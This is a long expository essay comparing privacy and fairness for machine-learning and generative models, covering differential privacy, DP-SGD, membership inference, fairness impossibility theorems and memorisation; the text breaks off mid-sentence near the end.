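# Is Privacy Really Easier Than Fairness for Generative Models?

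## The claim that privacy is easier than fairness

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to data. Models can harm people in ways their builders never intended, and much of the research on these harms concerns privacy and fairness. A model fails at privacy when it reveals facts about the people whose data it was trained on, and fails at fairness when it serves some groups of people worse than others. Researchers have tried to define both goals mathematically, so that developers can build models to meet them and others can check whether they do.

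Privacy is often considered an easier goal than fairness because it has one widely accepted mathematical definition, differential privacy, while definitions of fairness conflict. This view formed around models that choose among fixed labels, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or default. It isn't obvious that it also holds for generative models, which produce open-ended content such as text or images.

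### What Kearns and Roth claimed

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, have stated the comparison most plainly. Their 2019 book *The Ethical Algorithm* set out a programme for writing social values into algorithms as formal constraints. In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a short summary of the book, Kearns and Roth (2020) called the programme "most mature" in privacy, guessed that fairness research was about a decade behind, and predicted that "the study of fairness will be messier than the study of privacy". Their reason was that several reasonable statistical criteria for fairness are incompatible with one another, whereas differential privacy had already gone from a subject of mathematical study to a technology that companies and governments use.

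Roth went further in an interview that year, getAbstract's *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*. He called differential privacy "kind of the right definition" because it gives individuals strong guarantees and still lets analysts do powerful things with data. He did not expect fairness ever to reach that point, even as the field matured. More fairness by race might mean less fairness by gender, and he regarded such trade-offs as facts about the world that research could describe but not remove. He also thought that people offered more privacy, with all their usual services intact, shrug and say yes, while people offered fairness ask who gets protection, how much they get, and whether the aim is to help people at a disadvantage now or to make up for a past injustice.

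The claim came with a caveat that is important for generative models. Kearns and Roth wrote that differential privacy does not cover everything people mean by "privacy", and that no single formal definition could. They separated a person's secrets, which an analyst can learn only by examining that person's own data, from facts that follow from patterns in the population. Differential privacy protects only the secrets. In the getAbstract interview, Roth gave the example of the retailer Target, which worked out from a young woman's purchases that she was pregnant and mailed her advertisements for baby products before her family knew. Applying differential privacy to the data of Target's other customers would not have stopped this, because the pattern linking purchases to pregnancy does not depend on any one customer's record, and Target already had hers.

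In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google researchers, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) noted that people in machine learning often use "privacy" as shorthand for differential privacy, although the technique addresses only the anonymisation of data. It does not address other privacy questions, such as whether people knew about and consented to the use of their data, or whether a company collected more than it needed.

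The messiness Kearns and Roth had in mind lay mostly in choosing among definitions of fairness. They did not claim that fairness is harder to enforce once somebody has picked one. The most common kind of definition is group fairness, which requires some statistic, such as an error rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. A lender might require, for example, that creditworthy men and creditworthy women face the same rate of false rejection. Kearns told getAbstract that constraints like this are relatively easy to enforce, though he called them "cold comfort" to someone the lender wrongly turned down. Guarantees to individuals are much harder, and Roth estimated that usable versions were five to ten years away.

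Both men were writing about machine learning in general. Their 2020 examples were lending, hiring, bail and the targeting of healthcare, and they hardly mentioned generative models. Kearns (2023), by then also an Amazon Scholar, took up generative models in *Responsible AI in the generative era*. He wrote that fairness is harder to "define, measure, and enforce" for an open-ended model than for a narrow predictive one. But he made a parallel point about privacy. With a lending model, the worry is that it will leak a particular applicant's record. With a generative model, the worry extends from verbatim leaks to subtler copying, such as reproducing somebody's program with the variable names changed.

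Roth and Kearns were more pessimistic still in another joint interview, Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024). Roth said that finding a privacy violation used to take cleverness, but "now you can just talk to the model". He added that researchers know less than before about how to solve such problems, partly because they understand so little about how the models work. Kearns thought the field had "lost some ground scientifically". He had in mind the guardrail models that developers run beside a chatbot to catch toxic text as it appears, a cruder remedy than building the right behaviour in from the start. Neither man withdrew the 2020 comparison. They described lost ground on both goals, which leaves open whether privacy or fairness lost more.

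### How a language model learns, and what it can leak

A language model predicts the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. Given the opening of a fairy tale, "there was a great", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "wizard" and very low for "apricot". To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

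The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which number about a billion in a small model and hundreds of billions in a large one. Training begins with random weights. The training program runs the model on a random batch of real text passages and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. It then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another random batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

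Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the first and largest run, on general data, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Nearly all the training text is used in pre-training. To train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, Google researchers drew on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens of web documents, code and science articles (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). They first filtered out certain personal information, but they acknowledge that datasets this large can still contain sensitive material.

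The loss is computed the same way for general knowledge and private details. If a passage gives a woman's name followed by her phone number, the model lowers its loss by making those digits more probable after that name, just as it does by getting English grammar right. Memorisation is the encoding of specific training examples in a model's weights, beyond general patterns. The word does not imply that the model contains a file of the text; Sinha and colleagues specify that they mean only a statistical ability to generate the text in certain cases.

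Extraction means getting a model to output training examples it has memorised. Sinha and colleagues ran the usual laboratory test on about a million samples of training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared its continuation with the 50 tokens that followed in the original. They counted a sample as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the two differed by no more than a tenth in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into the other. Only someone who holds the training data can run this test, and it misses cases where the model reveals the same private fact in different words.

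Membership inference is a much less ambitious attack. The attacker already has an example and judges from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. In Kearns's essay, for example, a lending model that reports 100% confidence that an application will end in default was probably trained on that application and its outcome. The attacker learns only whether the example was in the training data, but that can be harmful when the data are cancer patients' records, because it reveals a diagnosis.

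### The definition of differential privacy

A survey method illustrates the idea. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people use illegal drugs. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, regardless of the truth. A drug user then answers yes with probability 75%, and everyone else with probability 25%. Anyone who answers yes can plausibly deny using drugs, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate. In an example from Damien Desfontaines's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, 1,000 people give 400 yeses. About 500 of the answers are random, and about 250 of those are yeses. That leaves about 150 yeses among the 500 truthful answers, so an estimated 30% of people use drugs.

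Differential privacy (DP) generalises the trick. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and gives out a result. The procedure may be as small as a count or as large as the entire training of a model, with the finished weights as the result. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one unit of data, present in one and absent from the other. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

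Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold in both directions, so one unit's presence cannot make any result much more or less likely. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. In the coin survey, the probability of a given answer differs by a factor of three between a user and a non-user, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ = 0.

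Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe δ as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may break, and say it should preferably be smaller than one divided by the size of the dataset. δ is kept tiny because the definition would permit a procedure that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that the methods in common use do not fail in that way, and that their guarantee weakens but does not disappear.

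What ε means for a person is easier to see through the eyes of an attacker. Take the worst one available, who knows the entire dataset except for a single unit and wants to know whether that unit was in it. Before seeing the result, the attacker puts the chance at p. Seeing the result can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so (ignoring δ) the attacker's confidence afterwards can be at most

p · e^ε / (p · e^ε + 1 − p)

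At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore reach at most 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88%. The same bound works downward, to about 12%, if the result suggests that the unit was absent. Here is the ceiling for several budgets:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% |
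| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

By ε = 5, then, the formal guarantee is weak. These are upper bounds, though, and a real attacker, who knows far less than the definition assumes, would normally fall well short of them.

Researchers took to the definition readily for several reasons. Its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows from other sources, whereas older methods of anonymising data failed against attackers with outside information. The guarantee also composes. If two procedures each satisfy ε, publishing both results satisfies 2ε, so an analyst can keep a running total of the privacy loss. Finally, the guarantee weakens predictably for related data, so if a person's details appear in two units, the guarantee for the pair is roughly 2ε.

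That last property makes the privacy unit, or what counts as "one unit", as important as ε. The natural unit in a hospital database is a patient, but text has no obvious unit. VaultGemma guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues state that if the same sequence occurs twice, each copy counts as a separate unit. The 88% in the table is therefore the upper limit for one sequence. If text appears in two sequences, the bound on ε doubles to 4 and the limit rises to about 98%. For a person whose name and address appear on dozens of web pages, the formula puts no useful limit on what an attacker could conclude.

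### How DP-SGD works

Abadi and colleagues explain why a developer can't get a useful differentially private model by training it normally and adding noise to the finished weights. Nobody has a tight bound on how much one example can affect the final weights of a neural network, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues instead controlled each example's influence during training. Each step of their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), works as follows.

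1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training examples enters with the same small probability, L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute a gradient for each example on its own. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch, which is much quicker to get.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 passes unchanged.
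4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every component of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The developer chooses σ, the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L and move the weights a small step against the noisy average.
7. Record how much of the privacy budget the step has used, and stop when the total reaches the limit.

Clipping and noise depend on each other. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and noise proportional to C hides the change. Without clipping, one unusual example could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would be sure to hide its effect.

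Much of the progress came from the record-keeping in the last step. Each batch is a small random sample, so most examples play no part in a given step, which reduces the privacy loss from that step. These losses add up over thousands of steps, but crude addition greatly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues invented a tighter method, the moments accountant. In one of their examples, each step samples 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵, and training runs for 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. For the same model, the better proof lowers the ceiling for an attacker starting at 50% from 99.99% to 78%. A published ε is a proven upper limit on leakage, and the true leakage may be lower.

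VaultGemma, for example, trained for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.61. Across a billion weights, that much noise forms a vector roughly 19,000 times C in length. The sum of the clipped gradients could be up to 518,000 times C in length if they all pointed the same way. They don't, so the useful signal is a good deal weaker. With the same noise and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible sum. Private training of large models therefore needs very large batches, which require a lot of hardware.

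*DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) calls DP-SGD the standard framework for private machine learning and criticizes one component, the fixed clipping limit, which developers must tune by hand.

### Five meanings of "easier"

A clear definition doesn't make a goal easy to reach, and a goal with a disputed definition can be easy to reach once someone settles the dispute. Comparing the difficulty of privacy and fairness therefore involves five separate questions: whether there is an agreed definition, whether anyone can measure if a model meets it, whether a developer can enforce it, what the downsides of enforcement are, and who bears them.

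Privacy is well ahead of fairness on definition, but agreement on the formula has not produced agreement on the numbers that go into it. Ponomareva and colleagues class a privacy budget (ε) of up to 1 as strong, up to 10 as reasonable and anything higher as weak, and they say there is no consensus on what to aim for with large models. Organisations that publish statistics have chosen very different values. Facebook used ε = 2 for data on people's movements, with one user's data for one day as the unit of protection, while the US Census Bureau used 12.2 for a demonstration release, with a person as the unit. Kearns and Roth called the balance between privacy and accuracy a policy decision with no universal answer. NIST, the US standards agency, finished guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims in March 2025, and co-author Gary Howarth made a similar point, speaking of "many gray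 areas". These disagreements are about the value of one parameter in an agreed definition, which is still a better position than fairness research is in.

Privacy can be harder to measure than fairness. Anyone with a lending model and a list of applicants marked by sex can quickly estimate the false-rejection rate for each sex, but an outsider cannot read ε directly from a finished model. Researchers can attack the model to see how much leaks, which gives a lower limit on ε, and compare that with the upper limit from the proof. Early audits of this kind required training thousands of models, while newer ones need only one. Even so, Ponomareva and colleagues report a large gap between the two limits when the attacker sees only the final model's predictions. Fairness can also be hard to measure, because the data often do not record who belongs to which group. In Amazon Science's *Responsible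 AI in the wild* (2023), Kearns and Roth recalled meeting this problem with speech recognition, where recordings carry no labels for race, age or gender. They and their colleagues instead compared error rates across accents, using speech they had to collect and transcribe specially.

Privacy has its best claim to being easier than fairness in enforcement, because a developer who follows the steps of DP-SGD gets a proof of privacy. But the proof covers only what went through those steps. Ponomareva and colleagues complain that many academic researchers apply the method loosely and forget that the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and the repeated trial runs for choosing settings also draw on the data. VaultGemma's developers, for example, describe its tokenizer as non-private. In narrow models, a developer can also enforce fairness by adding the chosen criterion directly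 to training, for instance by requiring that false-rejection rates for men and women stay within one percentage point of each other. In 2023, Kearns doubted whether anything similar exists for open-ended text.

Private training is slower, uses more memory and produces a less capable model. Computing a separate gradient for each example can slow a naive program by orders of magnitude, though good software reduces the slowdown to between 25% and 50%. The loss of capability is harder to reduce. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey that extends to language models, lists significant loss of performance among the usual consequences of DP-SGD. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer to ask how much data and computation would make the loss acceptable, because it shrinks with enough of both. That is a fair question for a company with Google's resources, but for a hospital with a few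 thousand records, there may be no feasible amount that is enough.

Privacy and fairness are connected because protecting privacy can harm some groups more than others. Kearns and Roth pointed out in 2020 that ordinary training already disadvantages minorities, because it minimises average error and a small group contributes little to the average. Differential privacy then limits how much a model can learn from any one example, which matters most for groups with few examples. Howarth similarly advises that small groups stand out in published statistics, so protecting them may take more noise. The 2025 survey lists the amplification of existing biases among the known problems of DP-SGD. If that holds for generative models, privacy looks tractable partly because some of the harm it causes appears as unfairness, which people working on privacy don't have to report.

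## What the proofs say about privacy, fairness and their conflict

Kearns and Roth based their prediction that fairness would be messier than privacy on a theorem that several reasonable fairness criteria cannot all hold at once. Researchers have also proved limits on privacy, and on achieving privacy and fairness in the same model. Nearly all these proofs concern models that choose among fixed labels, so how far they apply to generative models depends on each proof's assumptions.

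### Fairness criteria that cannot hold together

The theorem grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, because similar shares of the Black and white people who received it went on to reoffend, and the data supported both claims.

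Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no coincidence. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs on a group. The base rate p is the share of the group who will reoffend. Precision is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Any three of them determine the fourth:

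false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
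| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| All people rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in group B, although the tool is equally precise for both groups and misses equally many reoffenders in each. The developer could make the false-positive rates match by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B. Only 160 of the 320 people rated high risk in that group would then reoffend, so the tool's precision there would drop to 50%. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take the rating less seriously for group B.

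In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates of recidivism were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differ, a tool that is equally precise for both races cannot also have equal error rates for both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached the same conclusion for tools that give probabilities. They set three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group; people who do reoffend should get the same average score in each group; and so should people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, whether by human judges or software.

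These results rule out only combinations of criteria, and they apply only where errors can be counted against a true answer. An employer who uses a chatbot to sort applications into "interview" and "reject" is therefore bound by the same limits as Northpointe. A chatbot that writes stories or gives advice has no base rate or false-positive rate, so the theorems neither show that it must be unfair nor give its developer a criterion to aim for.

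### What makes the privacy guarantee strong

The requirements of differential privacy do not contradict one another in this way. Besides composition, differential privacy has a property called post-processing that is especially useful for generative models. As Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, nothing done later to the output of a private procedure can weaken the procedure's privacy guarantee.

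Suppose someone applies a function f to the trained weights. The result is in a set T exactly when the weights are in S, the set of weights that f maps to T. The definition of differential privacy bounds the probability of every such S, so the same bound applies to the result. The bound for the original training data therefore also covers text that the model writes, a compressed copy of the model, and a version that somebody fine-tunes on other data.

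The privacy guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cresswell points out that a failed membership inference attack does not prove a model is safe, because a stronger one might succeed. Fairness measurements have no similar guarantee, because a false-positive rate is measured on the people in the test data and can change when the model is used on a different population.

For a generative model, the guarantee can be very strong. Suppose one training sequence contains a woman's ten-digit phone number. A model trained without that sequence might have a one in ten billion chance of producing the number in one attempt. With VaultGemma's privacy parameters, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, training on the sequence can raise this probability to at most 7.4 in ten billion plus δ, which is still less than one in a billion.

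### How the guarantee weakens with repetition

The guarantee gets weaker if the phone number appears in k sequences instead of one. Let D₀ be the full training set, and remove those sequences one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on, up to Dₖ, which contains none of them. Each dataset differs from the next by one unit, so the definition applies at every step:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

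≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

After k steps, the factor in front of the probability is e^(kε), and the multiplier on δ is 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). This sum has k terms, of which the last is the largest, so it is at most k · e^((k−1)ε). Hence:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] + k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ

This property is called group privacy. Both the factor and δ grow exponentially with the number of copies. Here is the result for the same budget and the same phone number:

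| Copies | Factor e^(kε) | δ for the group | Ceiling on producing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | under 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 in a billion |
| 5 | 22,026 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 in a million |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.07 | 12% |
| 12 | 26 billion | over 1 | none |

The last step of the derivation is slightly loose. The exact sum gives a δ of about 0.008 at ten copies, which lowers the ceiling from 12% to about 6%. But at twelve copies, the exact sum sets no limit either.

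These are upper limits, and DP-SGD may leak far less from ten copies than the definition permits. A developer could get a useful guarantee for people whose details recur by making the person the privacy unit. That requires knowing which passages concern the same person, and web text seldom includes that information.

### What no useful release can prevent

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the more ambitious goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, later proved that no useful release of data can achieve this, as Watson (2026) recounts in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*. Any release that carries information can disclose something about somebody to an attacker with the right outside knowledge. Suppose an attacker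 knows that a certain lawyer earns exactly twice the average salary of nurses in her city, but does not know either figure. Publishing the nurses' average from a hospital survey then reveals the lawyer's income to the attacker, even though she was never in the survey.

Dwork responded by changing the goal. Differential privacy limits only how much one person's data can affect the output, so neither the disclosure of the lawyer's income nor Target's inference about its pregnant customer would count as a violation. A language model that has learned how people's circumstances relate to one another can expose strangers in the same way, whatever its privacy budget.

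Privacy and fairness are more alike than the usual comparison suggests, because in both fields an attractive goal turned out to be impossible. Privacy researchers have since agreed on a narrower goal, while fairness researchers are still choosing among several.

### A floor under the noise in DP-SGD

The definition is achievable, but a recent theorem limits how well the standard algorithm, DP-SGD, can combine privacy with utility. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) studied one pass through the training data (an epoch), divided into M steps. They assumed the attacker that the formal definition allows, who sees the noisy update at every step and knows everyone's gradients except the target's.

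This attacker subtracts all the known gradients and is left with M numbers, one for each step. If the target's example was not in the data, all M are pure noise. If it was, one of them is shifted upward by 1/σ, measured in standard deviations of the noise, where σ is the noise multiplier. The largest of M pure noise values is typically somewhat below √(2 ln M). When 1/σ is greater than that, the shifted number usually stands out, and the attacker can succeed just by looking at the largest. This leads to a condition on σ:

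σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

If σ is below the floor, the attacker does substantially better than guessing. With 390 steps, for example, the floor is 0.29, and below it the attacker's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most 0.56, compared with 1 for random guessing.

More data barely lowers the noise floor. For batches of 256, Ertan and van Dijk calculated a floor of about 0.24 for ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, and about 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion. Noise at the floor does not guarantee good privacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, it gave an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25.

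Ertan and van Dijk then measured how this much noise affects accuracy. With batches of 128 and 25 epochs of training, the noise cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.2% to 43.4%. It cut the accuracy of a model with 136 million weights that sorts news articles by topic from 91.4% to 82.6%. They conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy under worst-case assumptions.

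The theorem sets only a minimum level of noise, and how much a given level hurts depends on the batch size. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss was 40 points with batches of 128 but only 11 with batches of 512, though the larger batches also started from a lower accuracy. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.61 is about three times the floor for a run of its length, and that was tolerable because its batches held half a million sequences. The theorem also assumes an attacker who sees the individual updates, which somebody who downloads a finished model never does. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumptions about the attacker, not to DP-SGD as an algorithm, and they say it does not make private learning infeasible.

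Published privacy guarantees may not match how a model was trained. The usual accounting assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, because picking examples at random from a very large dataset is slow. Developers commonly report ε as if they had sampled at random, although Chua and colleagues have shown that shuffling can give a weaker guarantee.

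### Whether one model can be private and fair

The 2022 survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* divides researchers into those who see privacy and fairness as aligned and those who see them as opposed. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different kinds of fairness in mind.

The case that privacy and fairness align starts from individual fairness, which Dwork and four colleagues defined in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). It requires that similar people get similar treatment, meaning that the difference between two people's chances of each outcome must not exceed the distance between them on an agreed scale of similarity. Differential privacy has the same form, but it compares datasets instead of people, and the distance is ε times the number of records in which the datasets differ.

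Training with differential privacy gives a lender similar models from similar datasets, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will treat similar applicants alike. Privacy was easier to define than fairness because anyone can count the records in which two datasets differ, whereas somebody has to decide how similar two loan applicants are, and people will disagree.

The case for conflict usually starts from group fairness. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, reported that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, even for an algorithm with complete knowledge of the population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger statement. If a differentially private learning algorithm with δ = 0 always produces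 a classifier that is at least roughly fair, then every classifier it can produce gives everybody the same answer.

His argument has three steps:

1. If a classifier has zero probability under one dataset, it also has zero probability under any neighbouring dataset, because e^ε times zero is zero. By moving from neighbour to neighbour, one can get from any population to any other. The set of classifiers that the algorithm might produce is therefore the same for every population.
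2. Since the algorithm always produces a fair classifier, every classifier in that set must be fair for every population.
3. Take any classifier that rejects some person in one group and accepts some person in the other. One can invent a population in which nearly everyone like the rejected person would repay a loan and nearly everyone like the accepted person would default. The classifier is grossly unfair to that population, so only constant classifiers remain.

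The theorem holds for every finite ε, even an ε of 1,000, which gives almost no privacy. The conflict therefore comes from requiring guaranteed fairness on every population from a procedure that must give every outcome some small chance, and has little to do with how much privacy people get. Agarwal acknowledges that real populations are probably better behaved, and that an algorithm could reasonably count as fair if it produced a fair classifier with high probability.

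With those concessions, the two goals can coexist. Cummings and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that is private, keeps its accuracy and is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalised odds, which means equal false-positive and true-positive rates across groups. Their guarantee allows a δ above zero, as DP-SGD's does. Watson reports an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. A small neural network trained for both goals at ε = 0.1 reached 83.0% accuracy, against 84.1% for an ordinary one. It also cut the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions from 13 percentage points to 5.

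*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, even without a privacy requirement, for some populations any classifier with exactly equal true-positive rates across groups is no better than a trivial one.

### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, found a conflict that does not depend on which fairness criterion is used. It arises because datasets contain many rare kinds of examples.

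He studies classification and models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The label "bird", for example, covers many species photographed from many angles. He assumes that the algorithm does not know beforehand how common each subpopulation is and cannot reliably guess the label for one absent from its training data.

Suppose a dataset of n examples contains exactly one from some subpopulation. If that subpopulation is so rare that no other member will turn up, memorising the example's label gains almost nothing. If it makes up about one in n of the population, memorising the label helps with every later example from it. A learner cannot tell from a single example which is true, so the most accurate policy is to memorise the labels of all such examples, including the useless ones.

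How much this matters depends on how many subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, and a long-tailed distribution has many. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the kth most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. An algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm, whose error rate would be about 15% with ten equally common classes.

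He measures memorisation as the difference between the probability that the model labels an example correctly when the example was in its training data and the probability that it does so when the example was left out. The example counts as memorised if this difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Differential privacy limits the difference. If a model that never saw the example would guess right 10% of the time, then (ignoring δ) a model that did see it can be right at most 27% of the time at ε = 1, and 74% at ε = 2. With a thousand possible labels and a 0.1% chance of a lucky guess, the limit at ε = 2 is only 0.7%. The guarantee therefore blocks memorisation more completely when there are more possible answers, which helps protect phone numbers but also makes it harder for the model to learn rare facts that users want.

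Several experiments fit the theory. Feldman cites private models by Papernot and colleagues that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without privacy, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. Later, he and Chiyuan Zhang identified memorised examples in standard image datasets and found that removing them significantly lowered accuracy.

Limits on memorisation reduce accuracy more for people in small groups, because accuracy for them depends more on examples that occur once. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved a version of this in *How unfair is private learning?*, showing that on long-tailed data, an algorithm that is private and accurate overall cannot also do well on minority subpopulations. They found that giving up some overall accuracy can make the results fair even with strict privacy. Improving fairness can also weaken privacy. Cresswell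 notes that training methods that emphasise underrepresented groups make a model memorise their examples more strongly, which exposes those people to membership inference.

The argument has limits even for classifiers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that later work derived similar results from information theory, but says it is unclear how far these results extend to more typical datasets. It also notes that memorising labels can make a model worse if many of them are wrong.

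Feldman's theorem applies to language models only by analogy. It concerns labels, which reveal much less than passages of text, though he cites later work showing that for some natural kinds of data, an accurate algorithm must retain information about whole examples. A fact that appears in only one document might be the melting point of an obscure compound or the home address of a private citizen, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. A model that never learned the address would be almost as useful, because few users need it, but the developer would have to tell the two kinds of fact apart across trillions of tokens. The theorem therefore explains why training that rewards knowledge of rare facts tends to capture private ones as well, but it doesn't show that a good language model must memorise private details.

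### How clipping and noise affect a small group

Feldman's argument would apply to any private algorithm. DP-SGD adds its own difficulties because both of its protective steps can affect small groups more than large ones.

Noise added for privacy distorts results more for smaller groups, even in a simple survey. Suppose a researcher publishes the share of people in a group who answered yes, adding enough noise to the count to give ε = 0.1. In a group of 10,000, the noise in the published share has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, well below the ordinary sampling error of 0.5. In a group of 100, it is 14 points, nearly three times the sampling error of 5. The researcher adds the same amount of noise to both counts, but divides it by 100 people in the smaller group and by 10,000 in the larger one.

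Private training first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. This can reduce the influence of underrepresented groups, whose long gradients partly make up for their small numbers. Their gradients are often long, as Cresswell explains, because the model fits them less well and their loss is higher. Suppose a batch has 95 examples from a large group, each with a gradient of length 1, and 5 from a small group, each with a gradient of length 10, and the gradients within each group all point the same way. In ordinary training, the large group contributes 95 to the sum and the small group 50, which is 34% of the total. With a clipping limit of 1, each of the small group's gradients shrinks to length 1, so the group contributes only 5, or 5% of the total.

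Training then adds noise. Suppose the noise multiplier is 4, so the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in every direction, and the two groups' gradients are at right angles. The large group's contribution of 95 is about 24 times that standard deviation, while the small group's contribution of 5 is only 1.25 times it. The model therefore learns from the large group at almost every step, but the noise often obscures what it could learn from the small one.

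Raising the clipping limit to 10 restores the small group's 34% but does not solve the problem, because the noise has to grow in proportion, to 40. The small group's contribution of 50 is still 1.25 times the noise, while the large group's has dropped from 24 times to 2.4 times. The groups are closer to equal only because the large one is worse off. A batch ten times the size, with the same mix, would help both groups, but it takes more computation and uses up more of the privacy budget, since each example takes part in training more often.

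Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that similar effects persist over a whole training run. They analysed a small image-recognition network that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input consists of two patches, one holding the feature that reveals the class and the other holding random noise. Some features are common and others rare. For each group of inputs, Xu and Chen derived an upper bound on the model's final loss, and the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

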